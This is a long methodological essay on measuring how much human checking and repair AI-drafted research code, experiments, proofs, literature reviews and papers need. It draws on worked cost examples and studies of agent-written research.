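A small randomised trial is rarely worth running on its own. METR's first trial covered about 490 hours of work, which would cost around $74,000 at its hourly rate. Even so, its confidence interval was 37 percentage points wide. With 20 tasks instead of 246, the margin of error would be about three and a half times as large, roughly 65 points either way. A small team would learn more by using those 20 tasks to correct its estimates.

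A company that already pays its staff can run a trial more cheaply by assigning only a tenth of tasks to be done by hand. If 40 tasks each take two hours by hand and would have taken one hour with AI, the trial adds 40 working hours. The company should log every task that people withhold or abandon, along with their forecasts, to see which kinds of work are missing from the trial.

Whichever baseline a team uses, it should ask before each task whether the person would do it without AI. If not, the team should ask for the most time the person would spend on it by hand and use that figure in place of B. For people who run several agents, the team should divide the day into short periods and count each one once. Sampling what people are doing at random moments would also record the silent reading that METR's windows can miss.

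## Measuring repairs to research code and experiments

Research code is written mainly to produce a finding, and an AI-written analysis can run without errors, pass its tests and still compare the wrong groups. A team that times repairs to research drafts therefore needs to set a standard for the result as well as for the code.

### A required standard for results

A workable standard for an experiment or data analysis has four conditions:

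- **It runs.** The code finishes on a clean machine, using the stated data.
- **It makes the intended comparison.** The data, groups, outcome and statistical test are the ones the researcher meant to use.
- **It reproduces.** Another person who runs the code gets the same numbers or, if the method involves chance, similar numbers with new random seeds (starting values for the random-number generator).
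- **It supports the conclusion.** The written claim is no stronger than the numbers allow.

Agents can often make research code run and reproduce its results without help. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code received the original data and code for a set of published papers and reproduced every tested result for 78.0% of them, while Codex did so for 35.8%. But a wrong analysis can reproduce perfectly, so reproducing a study's results is little evidence that the study made the right comparison.

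A repair can get code running but make its results no longer comparable with earlier ones. Suppose a script crashes because 300 people have no income recorded. Deleting their records stops the crash, but the analysis now covers only people who reported an income. *AutoSOTA* (2026) describes an automated AI research system with a repair agent. The agent may fix whatever stops the code from running, but it may not change how the experiment scores results, which data it uses for training and testing, or anything else that makes the results comparable with the original paper's. People who repair drafts by hand can follow the same rule.

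For a more detailed checklist, a team could use the five types of failure that Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, looked for in AI-run social science. The five types are questions the data can't answer, errors in handling data or running code, designs that can't establish cause and effect, invented references or facts, and text that doesn't match the results.

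### Why merging and retention fit badly

A reviewer who merges a pull request decides that the code belongs in the project, which doesn't mean its results are right. For example, a lab might merge a tidy, well-tested experiment that unfairly trained the new method for twice as long as the baseline. Many one-off analyses are also never merged into a shared project, even when their results are correct.

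Retention is even less suitable, because researchers delete many useful scripts as soon as they have an answer. A script that checks a surprising result for duplicate records might take two hours to write by hand and 20 minutes of human time with an agent. If the researcher deletes it the same afternoon, its retention is zero, but it saved 100 minutes.

### Adapting each measure

| Measure for software | Counterpart for research | What to record |
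|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Accepted components | Which parts of the draft the researcher keeps after checking them |
| Edit distance | Edits by function | Which functions changed, and which reported numbers changed as a result |
| Time to merge | Time to a valid result | Human hours and elapsed days until the result meets all four conditions |
| Review rounds | Repeated runs | The number of reruns, the reason for each and its computing cost |
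| Retention | Later invalidation | The share of accepted results that someone later corrects or withdraws, and the hours spent relying on them |

An audit of one AI-written paper shows why acceptance should be recorded by component. In January 2026, the political scientist Andy Hall had Claude Code replicate a 2020 study of universal voting by mail and extend it to newer elections, which took the agent less than an hour. Straus and Hall (2026), in *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?*, describe how Graham Straus then rebuilt the extension by hand:

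| Component | Result of the audit |
|---|---|
| Replication of the original estimates | Exact match |
| Dates when California counties adopted a new voting system | 29 of 30 correct |
| New election results | Almost identical where both had data, but several races in Utah and Washington were missing |
| Main new estimate for Democratic vote share | 0.003, compared with 0.004 by hand |
| New estimate for turnout | 0.026, compared with 0.023 by hand |
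| Analyses beyond the original study | Questionable choices of data and method, and one requested comparison missing |

A researcher could keep most of this draft, add the missing races and discard the extra analyses. A single verdict on the whole paper would not show which parts need fixing.

A function, a named block of code that does one job, is a convenient unit for measuring edits. *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025) tests agents by removing functions from the code behind machine learning papers and having the agents rebuild them from the papers' descriptions. Agents did much worse as more functions were removed. A repair study could likewise count the functions a person had to rewrite. It should also record which results changed, because someone can rewrite 80 lines of plotting code without changing any numbers, while one wrong character in the function that selects the test data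 can invalidate all of them.

Repeated runs matter more in research than in most software. After fixing a bug in an experiment, a researcher usually has to run it again, and one run may not be enough. Suppose an AI model's score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a new training method seems to raise it by 1 point. With n runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is

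2 × √(2/n).

It takes 32 runs to reduce the error to half a point, which is small enough to distinguish a 1-point gain from chance. Starting 32 runs may take a researcher no longer than starting one, but they use 32 times as much computing.

### Human hours, computing cost and elapsed days

Suppose a researcher finds and fixes a training bug in 30 minutes, then reruns the experiment for two days on rented processors at a cost of $400. Reporting only the 30 minutes would leave out a cost that could matter more to a small lab. If an hour of the researcher's time is worth $100, the rerun costs eight times as much as the fix. A study should report the repair time, the rerun time and the processor cost separately, so that readers can decide how to weigh them against each other.

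Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) kept separate budgets in this way in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days to work, $3,000 of credit for running the AI model, and further credit for graphics processors. Two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 used about 35% to 40% of their AI credit. In a repeat of one project, GPT-5.6 Sol spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

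Studies often report only machine time. In *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), agents took an average of about 17 hours to carry out studies with human participants, not counting data collection. The paper compares this with the weeks or months of expert time that people can need, but the comparison leaves out human review, as do GDPval's "model time only" figures. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) gave agents up to 20 minutes to repair analysis code that no longer ran. This limit applies to the agent's time and doesn't measure how long a person would need to fix its work.

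### The cost of a missed error

Some errors survive the review, and people then build on a false result. Suppose an analysis would take a researcher 10 hours by hand. With an AI draft, review takes 1 hour and repair takes 1.5 hours, and the instructions take almost no time. The saving appears to be 7.5 hours. But there is also a 10% chance that the researcher misses an error and wastes 20 hours on follow-up work before discovering it. The expected saving is

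**10 − 1 − 1.5 − 0.1 × 20 = 5.5 hours.**

The saving of 5.5 hours is an average. The researcher saves 7.5 hours nine times out of ten and loses 12.5 hours the tenth time. A team that tracks only five such analyses has a 59% chance of seeing no missed error, in which case it will report a saving of 7.5 hours.

The draft breaks even when the chance of a missed error is 7.5/20, or 37.5%. Since a missed error wastes 20 hours, another hour of review is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by more than 5 percentage points.

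This example assumes that the researcher's own analysis would never contain such an error. If it would have one 4% of the time, the draft adds only 6 percentage points of risk, and the expected saving is 6.3 hours. The 20 hours is also an average. An error that someone notices the next morning takes little time to deal with, but one in a published paper can waste the time of people in other labs.

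### Estimating how many errors people miss

Teams can estimate how many errors have gone unnoticed by replicating a random sample of accepted results. A second researcher rebuilds each result from the raw data without seeing the draft's code, and the two researchers then investigate any difference large enough to change the conclusion. If 4 of 40 results are wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 24%. Over that interval, the expected saving in the example above ranges from 2.8 to 6.9 hours.

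Replication misses an error when the replicator makes it too. Straus at first recorded the same wrong adoption date for one county as Claude Code did, because the official website was confusing, and corrected it only after reading a press release.

A bigger problem was the definition of universal voting by mail. Claude Code counted a California county as having it once the county adopted the new voting system. But from 2020, the state mailed every voter a ballot, whatever system their county used. Straus's main estimate was 0.004 with Claude Code's definition and 0.009 after counting every California county as having it from 2020. A replicator who used only the draft's definition would have confirmed its result. Replicators should start from the research question and choose their own definitions.

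Planting errors is cheaper. A colleague inserts known faults into copies of some drafts, such as reversed labels or test data mixed into the training data, and sends them for review among the ordinary ones. If reviewers catch a share d of the planted errors, the number of real errors they missed is roughly

**missed = found × (1 − d)/d.**

Suppose reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, so d is 80%, and find real errors in 40 of 100 ordinary drafts. They have probably missed about 40 × 0.2/0.8 = 10 more. If no draft has more than one serious error, the missed-error rate is 10%. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 20 planted errors. The 95% interval for d runs from 56% to 94%, so reviewers could have missed anywhere from 2 to 31 real errors. The method also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If planted errors are easier to spot, the true missed-error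 rate is higher.

Reviewers should take this test with the tools they normally use, because AI can affect how well people check work. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* found that teams without AI caught 0.7 more major errors in published social science than AI-assisted teams, and 1.1 more than AI-led teams. The AI tools dated from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have changed.

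### What people found when they checked agents' research

Most studies of agent-written research have not measured how long people take to repair it, but the faults they describe give some idea of how much repair the drafts would need.

Kirgis and colleagues had researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers grade the agents' versions as conference reviewers would. One version scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering, running hundreds of experiments, fixing faults on rented processors and supplying code to reproduce every result. But they relied mostly on small, handpicked or artificial datasets and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't support. One agent tested a few possible signals inside an AI model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed.

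Those papers would fail the condition that the results support the conclusion. Correcting the code wouldn't help much, because someone would have to design new experiments, which could take nearly as long as starting again. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same weaknesses during the project, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Parts of the drafts were still worth saving, since the graders liked the literature reviews and found a few minor results interesting.

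This evidence comes from only two research questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. Other evidence is older. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that on a benchmark of replicating machine learning papers from scratch, the best agent in early 2025 scored 27% on a set of papers where people scored 41%. The survey found no later results.

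Zhu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out research on four health and population datasets in 200 runs. In half of the runs, it worked from start to finish without human approval. In the other half, prewritten code handled the data and statistics, and people had to approve the research question, the study design and the final output. Expert reviewers found critical failures in 72% of the runs without human approval and 16% of the runs with it. The difference was largest for population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where the rates were 88% and 16%.

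If every critical failure would otherwise have wasted 20 hours, cutting the rate by 56 percentage points would save about 11 hours per run. In a smaller experiment that separated their effects, both the human checks and the prewritten code contributed to the benefit. Although the critical failure rate fell to 16%, 35% of the checked runs still lacked a credible way to establish cause and effect, so the other 84% of results weren't all sound. People could also withhold approval, which stops a bad result from spreading but leaves the work unfinished.

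These studies do not provide enough information to calculate a net saving. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long the checks took. Straus and Hall report how long the agent worked but not how long the audit took. Kirgis and colleagues say that this kind of grading takes experts days, but their graders judged the papers without repairing them. A future study could also ask graders to bring each paper up to standard, and time the repairs using the procedure for fix-up studies.

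### From saved coding time to faster research

Saving coding time doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because coding is only part of the job. In July 2026, Kwa used an economic model to estimate the overall gain at Anthropic from its eightfold rise in merged code per person.

Kwa's measure is *serial researcher uplift*. An uplift of 2 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything twice as fast. In the simplest model, the value of research depends on the amount of code, q, and the amount of other work, o:

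value = q^β × o^(1 − β).

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, the uplift is

**U = 8^0.5 = 2.83.**

The uplift can exceed 2, even though coding took only half of researchers' time, because researchers now write more code and the extra code adds value.

The model also assumes a particular balance between code and other work. To relax this, Kwa uses a more general formula in which σ measures how easily one can replace the other:

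U = [βg^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1)),

where g is how many times as much code people write per hour of coding. Nobody outside Anthropic knows g, but for each σ, only one value of g would lead people to produce eight times as much code:

| Ease of replacement (σ) | Coding speedup per hour (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0× | 50% | 2.83 |
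| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code can substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute, people spend less time coding, so they can produce eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast. That leaves them far more time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speedup is enough to produce the same amount of code.

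The result depends much more on what the code is worth. When Kwa assumes that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66, and Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task, with a 95% interval from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 gives 4.4 times as much useful code and lowers the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

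Nate Rush, one of those at METR who disagreed, thinks a twofold uplift is plausible but objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from one metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. Kwa's simplest formula would then give an uplift of only about 1.6. Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time to best advance their research, but they may write extra code because they enjoy it.

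Staff surveys are no more reliable. The median respondent to an Anthropic survey in March 2026 reported a fourfold gain in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says AI is very unlikely to be as useful as making every employee four times as fast. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and wording.

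AI progress depends on computing power as well as people, so a researcher uplift doesn't speed up progress by the same factor. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt in which the overall speedup is (labour speedup)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45. With computing power held constant, an uplift of 2.83 makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

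### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) based its public case mainly on how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, rather than on how much code the company's staff wrote. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

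METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

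A trend in model scores reflects everything that affects progress, including new ideas and extra staff. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of it. If the pace of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. This is close to the 1.77 that follows from Kwa's simplest model, but the match is weak support for either figure because both are very uncertain and use different starting periods.

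The index also doesn't measure hours. Models could improve twice as fast even if researchers spent longer repairing each draft, as long as the drafts let them try many more ideas. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested struggled with open-ended research even though they could do the engineering.

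Readers can't fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is implying that the private case for acceleration is stronger than the public one.

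At least one private figure differed from the public message. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR used figures in the private version of Anthropic's report to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

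## Measuring repairs to proofs, literature reviews and papers

Proofs, literature reviews and papers are hard to score as a whole, but people can check them one part at a time. If a reviewer records how long it takes to check and repair each part, the total covers most of the human time the draft requires.

### Standards and units

| Draft | Required standard | Unit of repair |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Every step follows, the theorem is the intended one, specialists can follow the argument, and earlier work gets credit | One step |
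| Literature review | Every source exists and supports the claim that cites it, and the review covers the most important work | One claim with its citation |
| Paper | The results meet the four conditions for experiments, and the arguments follow from the results | One argument or result |

After checking a unit, the reviewer gives it one of four labels:

- *kept*, if it already met the standard;
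- *corrected*, if it does the same job as before with a fault fixed, such as a wrong citation;
- *replaced*, if the reviewer discarded it and wrote something else for the same purpose;
- *removed*, if the reviewer discarded it and put nothing in its place.

The reviewer records checking time for every unit, including those kept, and repair time for the rest. The reviewer also lists anything missing from the draft separately as additions, and this list can be long. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, the AI-generated draft of a climate report had 26 references. The authors raised this to 79 and then cut it to 67, so at most 39% of the final references came from the draft. The 13 authors logged about 46.5 hours in total, 73% of it in the phase that began with that draft.

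Retention can also be measured for individual claims or steps. *Claim-level retention* is the share of adopted claims still unchanged after a stated period, and *step-level retention* is the same share for proof steps. Suppose a team adopts a review with 40 claims. Within six months, the team changes two of them, one because a reader finds that it misreports its source and the other because a new study makes it out of date. Claim-level retention is 95%, but only the first change repairs a fault in the draft.

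### Steps that depend on each other

A false step in a proof can invalidate everything after it. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had people with mathematical training label 1,860 steps in 200 AI solutions to recent competition problems. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake or relied on an earlier mistake, and 42% of the steps were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right from start to finish.

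This rule suits an exam but exaggerates the amount of repair needed. Suppose step 4 of a 12-step proof is false and every later step depends on it. Under the rule, nine steps are wrong. If adding a missing condition to step 4 makes the rest valid, the reviewer makes one correction and keeps the other 11 steps. If nobody can repair step 4, the reviewer may have to discard most of the proof. Reviewers should therefore record which earlier steps each step relies on.

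Reviewers also need a label for steps they can't yet judge. The procedure in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) marks each step as verified, open or flawed, and a step stays open until the checker has confirmed everything the step relies on. A mathematician might spend three hours on an open step and conclude that it was correct, in which case the edit distance is zero and all three hours are review time.

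How long it takes to check a proof depends heavily on how thorough the check is. Labelling the solutions in *Hard2Verify* took over 500 hours, or about 2.5 hours per solution, including three rounds of review. For *ProofVerifier* (2026), four undergraduates labelled 864 AI proofs in about 90 hours, or just over six minutes per proof. That time includes labels from two people for each proof, and from a third when the first two disagreed. The problems also differed in difficulty, so neither figure is a general estimate of review time.

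### A literature review with six faulty citations

Suppose an AI system drafts a literature review with 40 cited claims. A researcher spends 2 minutes per claim checking whether the source supports it. In six cases the claim is true but the source doesn't support it, and finding a better source takes 15 minutes each time.

| Label | Claims | Checking time | Repair time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
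| Kept | 34 | 68 min | 0 | 68 min |
| Corrected | 6 | 12 min | 90 min | 102 min |
| All claims | 40 | 80 min | 90 min | 170 min |

If writing the review by hand would take 300 minutes and the instructions take almost no time, the draft saves 130 minutes. It would still save time with up to 14 faulty claims.

The edit distance is tiny. If the review has 3,000 words and each new citation replaces a surname and a year, the researcher changes 12 words, or 0.4% of the text. The invented team in the section on edit distance needed 5 minutes plus 0.4 minutes per word edit. At that rate, the repairs to this review would take 9.8 minutes, but they took 170.

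A researcher who checks only ten claims chosen at random finds 1.5 of the faulty ones on average. Checking and repair then take about 43 minutes, so the draft appears to save almost 260 minutes, but the review still contains four or five unsupported claims. These can waste time later, as missed errors in an experiment do.

Checking a draft's claims also can't reveal an important study that the draft never mentions. Before seeing the draft, a specialist can list the works that any good review must cover, and the researcher can then add whatever is missing. Comparing the whole reference list with someone else's is a poor test, because two good reviews can have very different lists.

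*AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared two reviews of how new technology affects growth and productivity in Britain. Two junior researchers with similar experience worked separately on the reviews in early 2024. One worked by hand and cited 20 studies, while the other used AI tools and cited 22. Only four studies appeared in both lists, although senior colleagues judged both credible.

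### Timed literature reviews

Egan and colleagues also recorded hours for each phase. The researcher using AI reached a first draft in 63.5 hours, compared with 99.5 by hand, a saving of 36 hours. But the government departments that had asked for the reviews thought the human draft was stronger. Revising the AI-assisted draft took 27 hours, compared with 18.25 for the human draft, so the final saving was 27.25 hours, or 23%. A study that measured only the time to a first draft would have overstated the saving by about a third.

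Each condition had only one researcher, so the whole difference could come from the researchers rather than the tools. The tools, which included ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2, are also long out of date.

Other studies have timed *data extraction*, the part of a review in which someone copies facts from each paper, such as the number of participants. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers each did 360 extraction tasks, half of them with an AI system's answers to check. The AI answers reduced the average time per task from 113.9 to 83.3 seconds and raised accuracy from 80% to 85%. The researchers said the answers needed checking but helped them find the right place in the paper.

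A randomised trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, found a similar reduction in time of about 23%. The 95% interval ran from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster, so the difference could be due to chance.

*Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports a larger saving. AI extraction and human review together took under 14 minutes per study, 22 minutes less than extraction by hand. The AI system took only 26.6 seconds, and human review took nearly all the rest.

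AI can also help people find studies they would otherwise miss. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* had two people pick the ten most relevant papers from lists of 100. When an AI system had ranked the list first, they took 44.2% less time and found 71.4% more of the relevant papers.

These savings come from narrow tasks where a person can quickly check an answer against the source. It is harder to judge whether a review draws the right conclusion from 20 papers that disagree.

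### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker is a program that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. When a proof passes, there is only a small chance that a bug in the checker let an error through, so people no longer have to check that each step follows. They still have to decide whether the formal statement is the theorem they wanted, whether readers can follow the argument, and whether the proof credits earlier work.

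OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof of October 2026 needed several of these checks. Physicists use quantum Yang–Mills theory to describe the strong nuclear force, and the proof established that the theory has a sound mathematical definition in four dimensions. After a computer had checked the proof in Lean, OpenAI took it to a committee of five outside experts chaired by physicist David Gross. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the Lean definitions matched the standard ones and the written proof. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the written proof ran to 1,147 pages and would come out after the Lean version.

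By 25 November, the committee had accepted the proof but had found two faults that no proof checker could detect. According to Douglas and colleagues, the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. The experts also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the proof relies on.

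A record of this case needs separate entries for correctness, the statement, exposition and credit. If it covered only correctness, the draft would appear to have needed no repair. Each entry also needs its own repair time. Adding a missing citation takes a minute, but working out which ideas came from which earlier paper may take days.

A wrong statement can be easy to miss and quick to fix. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes the statement false. Requiring the numbers to be positive repairs it in a few keystrokes.

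Other statements take far longer to check. The company Axiom has published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Lean's checker removes the need to read the proof, but a person still has to read the definitions that determine what the statement means. According to Xena, about 5,600 lines of code contain these definitions. At ten lines a minute, a speed chosen only for illustration, reading those lines would take more than nine hours.

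The theorem "checked in Lean" may also differ from the one in the paper's title. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. In one paper, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem posed in 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary from the paper. The record should therefore name the exact theorem that Lean checked.

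Running the checker can also require a powerful computer. Anthropic asked the blog's author to examine its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Making a proof readable is separate work from verifying it. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used AI to obtain new results on the equations of fluid motion. By Buckmaster's account, Lean verified the first proof on 22 August. The two mathematicians then had to turn difficult machine-written arguments into readable papers. That time counts as fix-up time if the standard is a publishable paper, but not if it is only a verified theorem.

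### Missing human hours

Several accounts of AI-written proofs report how long the AI took, but too little about how long people spent to calculate the time saved. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) compares two proofs that a step in translating computer programs preserves the programs' meaning. Experts wrote one by hand over several months. AI produced the other in about 96 hours, while people supervised intermittently and didn't log their hours. The AI proof also reused a known strategy, whereas the experts had to invent theirs. The AI proof's main file was about twice as long, which could make later changes slower.

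*Lower Bounds for Advection-Diffusion Equations* (2026) describes 14 AI proofs that passed an automatic check and that an expert then confirmed as correct. The AI system took less than 36 hours and cost about $600. The automatic check reduces the expert's work because the expert can ignore candidates that fail. If an expert needs an hour to review each proof and an AI system produces 50 candidates, of which 14 pass, the check saves 36 hours of the expert's time. But it also discards any failed candidate that the expert could have repaired quickly.

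### Repairing arguments in papers

An edit of only a few words can change a paper's main result and require a new analysis. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes how researchers prepared an AI-generated paper for a conference. They checked the code against the hypotheses and the figures against the code, then added statistical tests. They changed the draft's claim that one method "significantly exceeds" another to say that it performs "on par". A reviewer would label that result as corrected.

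The same researchers removed citations that didn't support the text and added important ones the draft had left out. In one round of revision, they inserted words equal to 32.8% of the draft's length and deleted 15.6%. These totals combine essential repairs with improvements to the writing, so each argument needs its own label.

Studies disagree about whether AI-written text needs more editing than human-written text. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) cites a finding that AI text needed much more extensive edits. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that, across 495 research abstracts, people made smaller changes to the AI-written ones when they didn't know who had written each abstract.

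The second result may partly reflect the abstracts' readability, since editors were more confident in their work when the text was easier to read. A person who finds a paragraph easy to read may stop looking for faults. Unlike editors overall, those with doctorates changed the AI abstracts more than the human ones. They may have noticed more errors, but edit distance alone can't show that, so researchers would also need to time the work and have an expert check each claim afterwards.

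### An idea from a discarded draft

A draft can be valuable even if none of its text survives. In an online discussion, Roberts (2026) quotes a physics paper whose key formula GPT-5.2 Pro first conjectured. Another OpenAI model then proved it, and the solution was verified by hand. The formula would have been valuable even if the physicists had discarded everything else GPT-5.2 Pro wrote.

Suppose a mathematician would need 20 hours to write a proof. An AI draft is wrong in most places but contains a substitution that simplifies the problem. The mathematician reads the draft for half an hour, discards the text and uses the substitution to write a new proof in 12 hours. The net saving is 7.5 hours, although the kept share is zero and the edit distance is close to 100%. In the net-saving formula, the salvage value, S, is the eight hours saved by the substitution.

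It is hard to know whether the author would have had the idea without the draft. Before opening the draft, the author can write down a plan and estimate how long the work will take. If the plan includes the idea, the idea doesn't count toward the draft's value. Otherwise, the author can estimate how long the idea would have taken to find, preferably as a range.

Literature reviews can benefit in the same way. K4DD's *AI and Rapid Evidence Reviews* (2026), on a pilot for the British foreign office, found AI tools particularly useful when people were first developing ideas and less useful for complex questions. A measure based only on the AI text that survives editing would miss much of that early benefit. The pilot's full report, Avis (2026), covers three kinds of tool and nineteen pieces of work, including evidence summaries and annotated bibliographies.

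### Drafts that lead to a worse argument

S can also be negative. Suppose an author has a sound outline and could write the argument in six hours. The AI draft takes a different approach that reads well, so the author spends four hours repairing it. A colleague then finds a flaw in the approach, and the author spends another six hours writing the argument from the outline. The job takes ten hours, so S is −4 hours. If nobody notices the flaw, the log will show a saving of two hours, even though the paper has a worse argument.

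AI feedback on a person's own text carries a similar risk. *All Quiet on the AI Front* (2026) describes an undergraduate mathematics programme in Duluth, Minnesota, that used an AI editor to flag problems in students' papers, without rewriting anything, before human editors saw them. The papers were better when they reached the human editors. But language models can often follow badly explained arguments that confuse human readers, so a student who relies on the AI editor's judgment may leave a confusing passage unchanged. The programme also found that students could be tempted to write carelessly and let AI tidy up.

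A second expert can check for this problem by comparing the author's original outline with the final argument, without knowing which is which. Labels for individual units won't reveal it, because every step of a worse argument may be correct. If the expert prefers the outline, the finished paper may be worse than what the author would have written alone, and the study should include the time needed to bring it up to that level.

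### Costs for peer reviewers

Authors can save time by leaving repairs to other people. *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025), a simulation of academic publishing, distinguishes papers that are ready to submit from papers that are ready to publish. Its scenario assumes, without measuring it, that AI lets researchers produce at least ten times as many papers ready to submit. If each paper needs three reviewers for four hours each, an author who submits ten papers instead of one uses 120 hours of other people's time instead of 12.

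Even one paper can shift most of the work AI saves its author onto reviewers. Suppose AI saves the author ten hours, but each reviewer needs an extra hour to find the faults. If two journals reject the paper and a third accepts it, each using three different reviewers, the reviewers spend nine extra hours in total and the net saving is one hour.

Mathematicians face the same burden outside journals. The Yang–Mills committee had "neither expected nor solicited" OpenAI's result, and it now wants to recruit more experts to review such claims. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026) presents a proof that its author developed with AI and tested repeatedly, removing claims that turned out to be false. According to the paper, nobody has yet checked every long argument by hand. It invites readers to report errors, and the time they spend on this should also count toward the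 total human effort.

### A form for a pilot study

For each draft, the author fills in one copy of this form. The example is the literature review above, with five minutes for instructions.

| Entry | When to fill it in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Required standard | Before requesting the draft | Every claim matches its source, and no key study is missing |
| Baseline time | Before requesting the draft | 300 min |
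| The author's own plan | Before opening the draft | Organise the studies by country |
| Instructing time | While requesting the draft | 5 min |
| Ideas kept from the draft | After the repairs | Organise the studies by method |
| Additions and the time they took | After the repairs | None |
| Other people's extra time | After outside review | 0 min |
| Later faults and the time they took | Six months after adoption | None |

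A second table has a row for every unit. These rows come from the literature review and from a proof:

| Unit | Label | Fault | Checking time | Repair time | Relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | Kept | – | 2 min | 0 | – |
| Claim 2 | Corrected | Source doesn't support the claim | 2 min | 15 min | – |
| Step 4 | Corrected | Missing condition | 25 min | 40 min | Step 2 |
| Step 5 | Kept | – | 10 min | 0 | Step 4 |

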